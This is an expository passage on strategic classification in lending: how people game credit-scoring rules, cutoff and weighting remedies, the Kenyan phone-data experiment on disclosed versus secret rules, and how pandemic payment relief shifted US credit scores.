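The lender wants its decisions to match each applicant's true class, which depends on their original features, so in this model nobody becomes a better borrower by changing a feature. The lender knows the cost function c but has to learn who is a good borrower from past examples.

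Hardt and colleagues prove that the lender can get close to the best achievable accuracy if the cost function is separable. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price g, and an applicant who changes features pays the difference:

c(x, y) = max(0, g(y) − g(x)).

If applicants can reach two sets of features equally easily, the lender gains nothing by accepting one and rejecting the other. It can rank applicants only by how hard their features are to reach and choose a single cutoff. The lender can find that cutoff quickly by trying each possible cutoff on its past examples.

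Other cost functions can make the problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can always get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which would let computers quickly solve a large class of problems that seem intractable.

### Moving the cutoff from 620 to 640

In an invented example, a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 620. Applicants can buy extra points for £10 each, and these points don't predict whether they will repay. Approval is worth £205 to each applicant, so nobody will buy more than 20 points.

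Suppose applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points. If the cutoff is 620, everyone with a true score of 600 or more gets a loan. The lender responds by raising the cutoff to 640, which someone with a true score of 620 can reach, while someone with 619 can reach only 639. The lender now accepts exactly the people it wanted, those with true scores of 620 or more, so gaming doesn't reduce its accuracy.

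The same sum works for a score with several features. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, consider a score that multiplies each feature i by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If a unit of feature i costs αᵢ and approval is worth β, applicants spend everything on the feature that gives the most points for their money. They can add at most

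β × the largest value of wᵢ / αᵢ

to the score, and the lender raises its cutoff by that amount.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, object to the assumption that a lender knows exactly how people will respond to its rule. A lender with that knowledge can cancel the effect of their responses on accuracy, at least for a common class of cost functions. But in the well-known examples of Goodhart's law, much of the difficulty was that nobody knew how people would respond.

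The cutoff of 640 in the example is right only if applicants can add exactly 20 points to their scores. If they can add 30, it lets in people with true scores as low as 610. If they can add only 10, it shuts out good borrowers with true scores between 620 and 629.

Differences in how much applicants raise their scores are a worse problem, because no cutoff can correct for them. Suppose half the applicants add 20 points and the other half add none, because they don't know the trick or think it dishonest. Before anyone adds points, 100 applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 619 and another 100 between 620 and 639, and the lender should accept only the second group. With a cutoff of 620, it accepts 50 people it should reject. With a cutoff of 640, it rejects 50 people it should accept, none of whom gamed their scores. A cutoff of 630 produces 25 mistakes of each kind.

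Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different cost functions of the type they study, there is some population on which a rule that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than a coin toss under the real ones. That population is a worst case, so a typical lender should do better. But they also found that in an ordinary bell-shaped population, small errors about costs could still do serious damage when the score had many features. By contrast, when Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even with a rough guess at the costs.

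A lender can also overestimate how much people can manipulate. It then sets its cutoff too high and rejects good borrowers who can't reach it, as in the 10-point case. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead recommend considering a range of plausible assumptions about how hard it is to manipulate, and choosing the rule that does best in the worst case. A lender might also measure this difficulty directly, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Kenya.

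### What the higher cutoff costs good borrowers

Even when raising the cutoff to 640 works perfectly for the lender, a good borrower with a true score of 620 must now spend £200 to get a loan they could have got without that expense if nobody gamed the score.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the least that a qualified person would have to spend to win approval, averaged over all qualified people:

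social burden = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that the rule accepts | Y = 1 ],

where Y = 1 means that the person would repay. The table applies this to the lender above, when everyone can add 20 points. Another 600 applicants have true scores of 640 or more, and for simplicity, everyone with a true score of at least 620 would repay and nobody else would.

| Cutoff | Bad borrowers accepted | Good borrowers who must buy points | Total cost to good borrowers | Social burden |
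|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 100 | 0 | £0 | £0 |
| 630 | 50 | 50 | £2,750 | £3.93 |
| 640 | 0 | 100 | £10,500 | £15.00 |

Applicants spend £10,500 on points at each of these cutoffs, but only bad borrowers spend it at 620 and only good borrowers at 640.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally if looking like a better risk always takes more money or effort. Any cutoff that makes the lender more accurate than the cutoff that would be best if nobody gamed also raises the social burden. They suggest that a lender could choose a cutoff in between, such as 630 here. However, a lender that doesn't bear the burden has little reason to do so.

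The burden can also fall unequally. Milli and colleagues found, in 301,536 American credit scores, that black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the cutoff therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy black applicants. If each point is also harder for them to gain, perhaps because they earn less and can't pay down debt as easily, the difference in burden grows. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise a score, so their results support the direction of the effect but not its size.

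In both models, all the money applicants spend on their scores is wasted. A high cutoff would be easier to defend if they reached it by becoming better borrowers.

### Rules that make honest effort worthwhile

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can lead people to improve rather than game the rule. In their model, people divide a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features, not which activities produced them.

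In one of their examples, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, the student will cheat. If each counts for half the grade, an hour of study adds 2 marks to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student will study.

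The teacher can't always find a grading scheme that encourages studying. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, a student could swap an hour of study for half an hour of each and gain 2.5 marks on both pieces of work instead of 2. Any grading scheme that rewards higher marks would then reward the swap.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if people can replace useful effort with useless effort and end up with better features, no rule that rewards better features will get them to make the useful effort. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features can get them to make it, and a computer can find the weights quickly. In lending, this is an argument for combining features that good financial habits improve together but that applicants would have to fake separately. For example, a bought account lengthens a credit history but doesn't increase the buyer's savings.

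Lasting improvement is also easier to encourage. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) looks at people who face a series of decisions and keep part of any improvement from one to the next. It shows that this lowers the effective cost of improvement from c⁺ to (1 − βγ)c⁺, where β and γ, both below 1, reflect how much people care about the future and how much of the improvement they keep. If a unit of improvement costs £100 and a unit of gaming costs £40, no one-off rule can make improvement the better choice. But if β and γ are both 0.9, improvement effectively costs £19, and a well-designed series of decisions can encourage it.

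Applicants just below the cutoff may be the hardest to persuade to improve rather than game the classifier. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), gaming takes less effort than improvement but is less reliable. These applicants need only a little luck to pass, so they prefer to game.

### Improvement depends on cause and effect

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator already knows which activities are useful. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show how much knowledge that requires. They imagine a software company that notices that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects, whose code is public. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may be more likely to contribute. The company's records could look the same in both cases. If it starts rewarding contributions,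 applicants will improve in the first case and waste their time in the second.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = average of Y after people respond to f − average of Y before,

where Y is the quality that the company cares about. A rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

They then prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering what causes what. Suppose a program could take any set of records and any cost function, and either find a rule that encourages improvement or correctly report that none exists. You could give it the engineers' records and a cost function under which people can change only their contributions. The program would find a rule if contributing makes people better engineers, and report that none exists if it doesn't. Its output would therefore settle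 a causal question, which records alone often can't do.

A company could still get lucky, or it could run an experiment, such as paying some randomly chosen engineers to contribute and seeing whether they improve. But it can't expect to find good incentives by applying a clever training method to old applications alone.

### Should a score use only causal features?

A common piece of advice is to use only features that cause the outcome, so that anyone who improves their score also improves the outcome. This is a sensible first check, but it can fail in several ways.

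Many features can change with or without a change in the applicant's risk. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people often change a visible feature through actions the lender doesn't see. For example, borrowers can reduce the debt on their credit report by paying it off with their own money or by borrowing from a relative to clear it. Using their own money makes them safer, while borrowing from a relative may not, but the report shows the same number in both cases, so calling the feature "causal" doesn't help the lender tell them apart.

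A feature that causes nothing can also encourage improvement. Suppose training makes people more skilled, and skilled people produce better portfolios. An employer that scores only portfolios is using an effect of skill, not a cause. But if training makes a good portfolio much easier to produce, applicants will train. Miller and colleagues work this out for an applicant who can change training by a₁ and the portfolio by a₂, at a cost of

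½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²), where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

If each unit of portfolio quality adds one point to the score, the applicant does best by choosing a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁. Skill rises one for one with training, so the improvement is −C₁₂. When C₁₂ is negative, each activity makes the other easier, and the applicant becomes more skilled. When C₁₂ is zero, the applicant only polishes the portfolio.

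Even a model that uses only causal features can become less accurate. Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*, note that the model's errors may be larger for the feature values that people move towards. Suppose a lender fits a straight line to the relation between savings and repayment, but the true relation is a curve. The line may fit well where most past applicants were and badly just above the new cutoff, where applicants now cluster. Retraining can fix this problem, which is known as covariate shift.

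Dropping a feature because it is only a correlate may also waste useful information. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer that scores one causal feature and one that only correlates with talent. While the second is secret, talented applicants stand out without much effort. Once the employer publishes its rule, weaker applicants can copy that feature with almost no effort, so talented ones have to put more effort into the causal feature to stay ahead. The employer can end up with more productive recruits even though the correlated feature has become useless. But in most cases where publication helps the employer, it leaves applicants worse off. The argument is purely theoretical, while the Kenyan experiment provides empirical evidence on the value of secrecy.

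Better advice would be to ask how an applicant could most easily change each feature. If the easiest way also makes them a better borrower or worker, the feature is fairly safe to use, whether or not it causes the outcome itself.

### Choosing a cutoff when applicants really improve

Real improvement by applicants changes the calculation behind the 620 and 640 cutoffs. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extends Hardt and colleagues' game to cases where changed features also change outcomes, so a model has to account for both changes. Shrivastava and colleagues make the simpler assumption that P(Y | X) stays the same, so an applicant who moves from 610 to 630 becomes exactly as likely to repay as people who were already at 630.

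Raising the cutoff above 620 then has a new advantage, because everyone who makes the effort to reach it becomes a better borrower. But the cutoff no longer has to be 640 to keep out people who only look better. Shrivastava and colleagues state that with a single feature, the most accurate cutoff lies between the one that ignores people's responses (620 in the example) and the one that treats them all as gaming (640).

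The upper limit depends on how repayment rises with the score. In the example, the limit holds if repayment rises steadily or levels off above 620. If repayment hardly improved between 620 and 640 and then jumped at 645, the lender would make fewer mistakes with a cutoff of 645. The lender would lose a few borderline customers between 620 and 624, but everyone from 625 up would raise their scores to 645 and become a very good risk.

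P(Y | X) doesn't always stay the same when applicants respond to the rule. It changes when someone pays to be added to a twenty-year-old credit card account, because the buyer doesn't start repaying like a person with twenty years of experience. It may stay nearly the same when someone pays off a card or finishes a course. A lender that treats every response as improvement will set its cutoff too low if many of its applicants are gaming the rule, and it can't determine how many will from the data it has before launch.

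### When retraining settles down

A lender that can't predict how people will respond could retrain its score on new data and hope the score stabilizes. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict.

θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) for the applicants and outcomes that the lender will see once it uses that model. The lender retrains by using θ₀, collecting data from D(θ₀), fitting θ₁ to that data, and repeating the process with θ₁. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its use gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would make smaller errors when each is tested on the data that results from its own use.

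A one-parameter example illustrates the process. Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants repay, and the lender scores them only on whether their credit history is longer than the median. It predicts that the half with longer histories will repay at a rate of 80% plus θ percentage points, and the other half at 80% minus θ. Before anyone games the score, the true rates are 92% and 68%, so the lender starts with θ = 12.

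The more weight the score gives to a long history, the more people buy their way into the top half and push honest applicants out of it. If each point of weight reduces the true difference by half a point, then

true difference from the average = 12 − 0.5θ.

When the lender uses θ = 12, it finds that the true difference is only 6 points, so it retrains and uses θ = 6. Fewer people then buy accounts, and the true difference rises to 9. Further rounds give 7.5 and 8.25, and the process settles at 8, where 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8.

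If each point of weight instead reduces the true difference by 1.2 points, the weight swings more widely with each retraining. It goes from 12 to −2.4, then to 14.9, −5.9 and 19.0. The lender alternates between trusting long histories too much and treating them as a bad sign. In this example, retraining converges only if a one-point change in the weight changes the true difference by less than one point.

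Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges from any starting point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the model's average error rises as its parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how much the slope of the error can change when the data change. Retraining is therefore guaranteed to converge when people respond mildly and the error rises sharply enough away from the best model. If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but in some cases it never does.

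### What convergence doesn't guarantee

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. The table shows the average squared error in the example with milder gaming, with rates written as fractions.

| Weight θ | True difference from the average | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore credit history) | 12 | 0.1600 |
| 12 (original model) | 6 | 0.1600 |
| 8 (stable) | 8 | 0.1536 |
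| 6 (optimal) | 9 | 0.1528 |

The original model is no better than ignoring credit history. Retraining recovers most of the loss, but the best weight is 6, which underrates long histories so that fewer people will fake them. Retraining doesn't stop at 6, because the data collected at that weight show a difference of 9, which pushes the weight higher. To find the optimal model, a lender needs to know how applicants would respond to weights it isn't using. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond only weakly, which limits what a lender loses by settling for a stable one.

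A stable model can also cause the outcomes it predicts. For example, a lender might charge higher interest to borrowers it predicts are riskier, which makes some of them default. If the actual default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate, retraining converges on a prediction of 8%. The prediction is then perfectly calibrated, but half of the defaults happen only because the prediction led the lender to charge more interest.

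Gaming continues at the stable weight of 8. Applicants keep buying accounts, which the lender now expects, and honest people with middling histories keep losing their places in the top half.

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a public set of credit records, training a model to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind within two years. They simulated borrowers who changed a few features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky without changing whether they fell behind. Repeated retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when borrowers responded mildly, but never settled when they responded strongly. The credit records were real, but the researchers chose how strongly borrowers responded, so a lender can't use the simulation to predict which result to expect with its own customers.

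## Credit scores from phone use: the Kenya experiment, 2018 to 2025

Perdomo and colleagues had to assume how strongly borrowers would respond to a score. A later experiment in Kenya measured the response, using a kind of score that looks easy to game. The experiment imitated digital credit, small loans that a lender approves automatically and pays out through a mobile phone. Kenya's first digital loan, M-Shwari, appeared in 2012 and used a simple rule to assess applicants by their use of mobile money. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, count more than 68 products that followed it. By then 27% of Kenyans had taken out a digital loan, and more had loans from these services than from banks or microfinance.

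### Why phone use predicts repayment

Few people in poorer countries have a credit history, but most have a phone, and the phone company keeps a record of every call and text. Björkegren and Grissen suggest several reasons those records might predict repayment. Someone whose phone use follows a monthly cycle may have a salary. Someone who keeps their use steady may be careful with money, and someone whose calls get returned may have friends and contacts to rely on.

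"Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment" reports a test on 7,068 customers of a South American phone company, which had moved them from prepaid plans to monthly bills. About 11% fell more than 15 days behind. The riskiest fifth, judged by earlier calls and texts, were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth. Given one random defaulter and one random payer, the phone models identified the defaulter 61–76% of the time, compared with 51–57% for models using credit bureau files and 50% for guessing. Most of the bureau files held very little information, so they were a weak benchmark. The phone records all predated the offer of a monthly bill, so customers had no reason to game them.

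Even less information can predict default. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships goods first and collects payment later. Customers leave a "digital footprint" when they visit the site and register, such as their type of phone and the time of day. The footprint alone ranked a payer above a defaulter 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a credit bureau score and 73.6% for the two together. In the published version, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) write that footprints "match" bureau scores, which is fair given the small gap.

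The average default rate among customers with a bureau score was 0.94%. The last column of the table is a guess at how a customer who knew the rule would get around it.

| Customer | Default rate | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an Android device | 1.79% | Borrow an iPhone or use a computer |
| Has a Yahoo email address | 1.96% | Open another account |
| Orders between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% | Wait until morning |
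| Mistypes their email address | 5.09% | Check the spelling |

Berg and colleagues accept that the Lucas critique applies to their results. As with the tailored letters, the digital footprint would lose its value if bad payers could copy good ones without money or effort, and might gain value if copying were too hard or expensive for them. They argue that some features are expensive to change, such as owning the newest phone, and that others would require people to change their habits. This seems too optimistic for most of the features in the table. They also worry that people would start to watch everything they do online in case a lender sees it. None of this comes from their data, which don't show how customers behave once they know the rule.

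### How far people move

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, start from a linear score, α + β′x. Here x lists a person's features when nothing depends on them, β lists the points for each unit of each feature, and α is a constant that everyone gets. A person can change x to z, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. With one feature, they choose z to maximise

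α + βz − ½c(z − x)²,

where c measures how hard the feature is to change. Small changes are cheap, but each further step costs more than the last. People stop when the next step costs as much as it earns, which is where c(z − x) = β, so z = x + β/c. With several features the costs form a matrix C, which also records whether changing one feature makes another easier to change. The same calculation gives

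z = x + C⁻¹β.

The constant α has dropped out, because people get it whatever they do.

If a feature is equally hard for everyone to change, everyone changes it by the same amount. If each unit of the feature adds β = 2 points and c is 4, each person adds half a unit and gains 1 point. The lender can cancel this by lowering α by 1, just as raising the cutoff to 640 cancelled a uniform gain of 20 points.

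Suppose c is 1 for half the applicants and 4 for the other half, and is unrelated to how well they repay. The first half gain 4 points and the second half gain 1. If the lender lowers α by the average gain of 2.5, the first half's scores are 1.5 points too high and the second half's are 1.5 points too low.

No value of α can fix uneven gains, just as no cutoff could, but a lower β can help, because the gain from gaming is β²/c. Halving β cuts the gap between the two halves from 3 points to 0.75. But it also gives too little weight to what the feature really shows. If the right weight in clean data is 2 and the feature has a variance of 1, the average squared error that the lender can influence is

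(2 − β)² + β⁴ × Var(1/c),

where Var(1/c), the variance of 1/c across applicants, is about 0.14 here.

| Weight β | Error from underweighting | Error from uneven gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The best weight is a third lower than the one that fits the clean data. Dropping the feature is worse than ignoring the gaming.

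Borrowers who can game a score equally easily may still game it to different degrees if the score sets the price of a loan. Gamba and Hennesy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, model a lender that charges interest according to predicted risk. An extra point then saves a risky borrower more than a safe one, so risky borrowers game more. Gamba and Hennesy also find a case in which the lender should encourage gaming. If each borrower can make only one change of a fixed size, and the feature is a strong enough predictor, the lender may do best to raise the feature's weight until everybody makes the change. The lender can then correct for the uniform shift by adjusting the constant in its scoring formula.

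### Ridge, lasso and the manipulation-proof rule

Lenders whose models use many features often shrink the weights to stop the model from relying on flukes in the training data. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared weights. Lasso limits the sum of their absolute values, which usually sets many weights to exactly zero.

Hennessy and Goodhart show that the same budgets limit the damage from gaming. If everyone faces the same quadratic cost c for changing each feature, a lender that ignores gaming will overrate each applicant by the sum of the squared weights divided by c, which under ridge is t/c. With weights of 2 and 1 and c = 4, the overrating is 1.25 points. For the overrating to match the lasso budget, the cost function has to be more unusual, with almost no cost for changing a feature by up to one unit and a prohibitive cost for any larger change. Everyone then moves each scored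 feature by one unit, and the overrating is 2 + 1 = 3 points, which is the lasso budget.

Tighter penalties are a crude remedy, since a lender facing identical costs can simply correct α. Hennessy and Goodhart propose a more general procedure that works on the clean training data:

1. Pick a candidate set of weights.
2. Work out how each person in the data would have changed their features if they had faced those weights, and alter the data to match.
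3. Measure the prediction errors on the altered data, add any penalty, and keep the weights with the lowest total.

When the cost of changing a feature depends on the absolute size of the change, this procedure keeps the weights the same and lowers the constant. When the cost depends on the percentage change, as it might for a company inflating its accounts, the procedure lowers the weights instead. For example, if the clean data give a weight of 3 and c is 4, the procedure sets the weight to 2. At that weight, everyone inflates the feature by 2/4, or 50%, so the effective weight on the original value is 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same as in the clean data.

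The resulting rule is manipulation-proof only in the sense that gaming no longer spoils its predictions. Applicants still spend time or money gaming it, and anyone who stopped would get a lower score than they deserve. As with the higher cutoff, the lender doesn't bear the burden of gaming, so it will penalise large weights less than a planner who took that burden into account.

All of this assumes that the lender knows the costs.

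### Measuring the costs

Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. They built an app called Smart Sensing and enrolled 1,557 smartphone owners. The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use. Financial regulations stopped the researchers from making loans, so the app offered cash rewards in a new challenge each week.

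In some weeks participants got a flat payment, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In others the app paid them for one particular behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so people paid for calls were no different on average from the rest, and any extra calls were due to the reward.

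The cost, c, can then be calculated from z = x + β/c. If a reward of 2 cents a call (β) raises the average from 40 calls a week (x) to 44 (z), each cent has added two calls, so c is 0.5. The table gives some of the estimates for people without advanced technical skills.

| Behaviour | Cost c | Extra actions a week per cent of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
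| Texts in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contacts list | 1.93 | 0.5 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, which cost more. Complicated features, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Some of the best predictors, including the phone's average battery level, were among the easiest to game.

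Individual estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, each cent of reward per text added an estimated 24.5 texts a week, with a standard error of 16. The data were also too noisy to estimate whether changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change, so the final model leaves those effects out.

The difficulty of gaming also varied between people, and in the theory this variation causes the lasting damage. People who were better at gaming than 90% of participants found it about twice as easy as those who were better than only 10%.

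A lender might not need a full experiment. The researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to such rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still predicted income much better than a rule that ignored gaming, and predicted intelligence about as well.

### Secret and disclosed rules

In the last stage, the app rewarded participants if it classified them as a certain type of person. One challenge promised up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. Other challenges were based on intelligence, marital status, technical skills, number of friends and several measures of phone activity. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard lasso rule or to a "strategy-robust" rule, which they had fitted by predicting how people would respond to it. Each rule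 used at most three features. These are the two rules for income, in cents.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 301 | 305 |
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | not used |
| Each evening text | not used | −0.12 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls and cuts the weight on texts sent by nearly three quarters.

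The researchers also randomly chose who would see the formula. Everyone else learned only what the app was predicting. People in focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app rounded the numbers in the formula and put it in words, such as "plus 5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make" (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). It also had a calculator with sliders.

The next table covers all the challenges together. The error is the root mean squared difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, given their real characteristics.

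| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The secret row uses the same 1,344 participant-weeks for both rules, because people who couldn't see the formula could not respond differently to the two rules. The disclosed row uses 1,246 for the standard rule and 1,298 for the robust one.

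Disclosing the standard rule made it 23% less accurate (standard error 5.9 points). Björkegren and colleagues report that the disclosed robust rule was 9.3% less accurate than the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). An earlier version of their study put this loss at about 8%. This is the right comparison for a lender that now keeps a standard score secret and is considering publishing a robust one. Compared with its own accuracy when secret, the robust rule was 11% less accurate once disclosed.

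When both formulas were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.02). Björkegren and colleagues estimate that robust rules remove 59% of the performance loss from disclosure, but with a standard error of 18.7 points, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of it.

### From rewards to loans

The result is much weaker for income alone, the characteristic closest to creditworthiness. The disclosed robust rule had an error of $3.48, compared with $3.68 for the standard rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). In some of the other challenges, the app predicted things like how many texts the participant had sent in an earlier week. A rule that infers past texting from present texting is very easy to game, so these challenges may account for much of the robust rule's overall advantage.

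Phone use also explained less than 3% of the differences in income between participants to begin with. On that basis, paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about $3.62, compared with $3.57 for the standard rule when nobody gamed it. Disclosure then raised the standard rule's error on income by 13 cents. That estimate is imprecise too, but it is more than the roughly 5 cents the rule had gained by using phone data. A percentage change in the error can therefore understate how much useful information a score has lost.

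The behavioural model was more useful for choosing a rule than for forecasting the damage from gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. People gamed those rules far less effectively than their responses to the simple rewards had implied. For the robust rules, the model predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

Participants in the experiment didn't borrow money. They earned rewards they could keep, similar in size to a typical Kenyan digital loan, which averaged $4.80 in one study. A $5 loan is worth less than a $5 gift to a borrower who means to repay it, which suggests that honest borrowers would game the score less than the participants did. A borrower who doesn't mean to repay has as much to gain as the participants did, and may expect larger loans later. The people most eager to game the score in real lending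 could therefore be the worst risks, a link that the experiment excluded by design.

The rules were also simpler than those of real lenders. Payments rose smoothly with the score, so everyone had some reason to add another call. If a lender uses a cutoff, people just below it have a strong reason to game the score, while people far below it have none. Commercial scores may also combine hundreds of features in ways too complex to show as a formula on a phone screen. Such a score would be harder to game, but it would also be harder for the lender to predict how people would try.

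### Should lenders keep their rules secret?

Keeping the formula secret worked in the experiment. Among people who didn't know it, 38.5% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who did. In the income challenge, people without the formula were trying to look rich, but they made about five fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, roughly the opposite of what the formula rewarded. These changes were small enough to be chance.

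But the experiment was an easy test of secrecy. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and nobody faced a secret rule after seeing the formula for the same characteristic. Real borrowers can apply repeatedly, compare notes and pay for advice. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out the algorithm hidden from ordinary customers, and took $30,000 in a day. A lender that relies on secrecy may not find out that someone has worked out its rule until the loans go bad.

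Lenders may not be able to keep their scoring fully secret. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, and Gamba and Hennesy quote Fair Isaac as saying that regulated markets require lenders to be able to explain credit scores. The experiment tested only the two extremes, giving people either the complete formula with a calculator or no information at all. It did not test partial disclosure, such as telling rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

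The experiment also didn't test the best argument for publishing a rule, that people might respond by improving. Sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income, but a published score that rewarded paying bills on time could change how people repay. The 23% therefore doesn't measure the loss from disclosing that kind of score.

A lender can use a robust rule and also keep it secret. When there was no reward for gaming, the robust rule's error was only 2% higher than the standard rule's, a small increase given how much less the lender would lose if the formula leaked.

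## Pandemic payment relief and the meaning of a credit score, 2020 to 2026

In the Kenyan experiment, people changed their features to earn rewards tied to a score. By contrast, millions of American credit scores rose after March 2020 because the government let borrowers stop paying some of their loans and lenders kept reporting those loans to the credit bureaus as current, meaning paid up to date.

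The reports would have changed in the same way if no lender had ever looked at a credit score, so this is drift caused by record-keeping, not a Goodhart effect. The drift is unusually large, and Federal Reserve researchers have followed it in a 5% sample of US credit records.

### Loans that couldn't be late

The pause on federal student loans covered about 38 million people and 90% of all student debt, according to the Boston Fed's *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers' Credit Access* (2025). The pause lasted until September 2023. For the next year, known as the on-ramp, borrowers owed payments again, but missed payments didn't appear on their credit reports. When a loan became more than 90 days late, the Education Department reset it to current.

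The relief also changed existing credit records. The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) explains that in 2020 all loans that were behind, but not yet in default, became current. Among people who had been behind in 2019, the median score rose from 501 at the end of that year to 575 a year later. Defaulted loans stayed on file as defaults until late 2022, when the Fresh Start programme marked them current too. The median for those borrowers rose from 564 in early 2022 to 608 in early 2023. By the end of 2024, the median was 103 points above its end-of-2019 level for borrowers who had been behind and 72 points above for those who had defaulted. Scores hardly changed among borrowers who had paid on time throughout 2019.

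Some of the 103-point recovery would have happened without the relief. The New York Fed picked the first group because they had missed payments in 2019, so their scores started low, and a missed payment counts for less as it ages.

Homeowners could ask for forbearance, an agreed pause in payments. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores 'May Lose Some Power' After Covid* (2021) reported that about 13% of mortgage borrowers had forbearance for at least a month in the first year. Their scores rose by an average of 14 points, compared with 7 points for borrowers who kept paying, according to the New York Fed analysis it described. The Fed's researchers warned that scores might become a weaker signal of creditworthiness.

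### Cleaner files and more cash

Suppose 1,000 people have clean files and default at a rate of 5%, while 200 have a late payment on file and default at a rate of 30%. If a change in reporting removes the late payments, all 1,200 have clean files, and their default rate is

(50 + 60) / 1,200 = 9.2%.

This is an example of conditional shift. If the relief also halves everyone's risk for two years, the rate among people with clean files is 4.6%, slightly below the original 5%, so a lender that checks its score will find nothing wrong until the relief ends.

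The Boston Fed calculates that the US pause on student loan payments freed an average of $280 a month for each of the 17 million borrowers who had been making payments. Stimulus cheques and lockdowns helped other people pay down their credit cards. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of consumers with subprime scores, below 620, fell from about 23% to 18%. Someone who pays off a card with a stimulus cheque really is a safer borrower, at least until they run the balance up again.

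The Boston Fed tried to isolate the effect of the records by comparing student borrowers aged 25 to 40 with and without an old student loan default on file. Right after the pause began, scores rose by 33 points for those with a default and 14 points for those without. The Boston Fed attributes the difference mainly to the erased defaults. But the New York Fed reports that defaulted loans weren't marked current until late 2022, so the early part of this gap probably had some other cause, such as old negative marks counting less toward scores.

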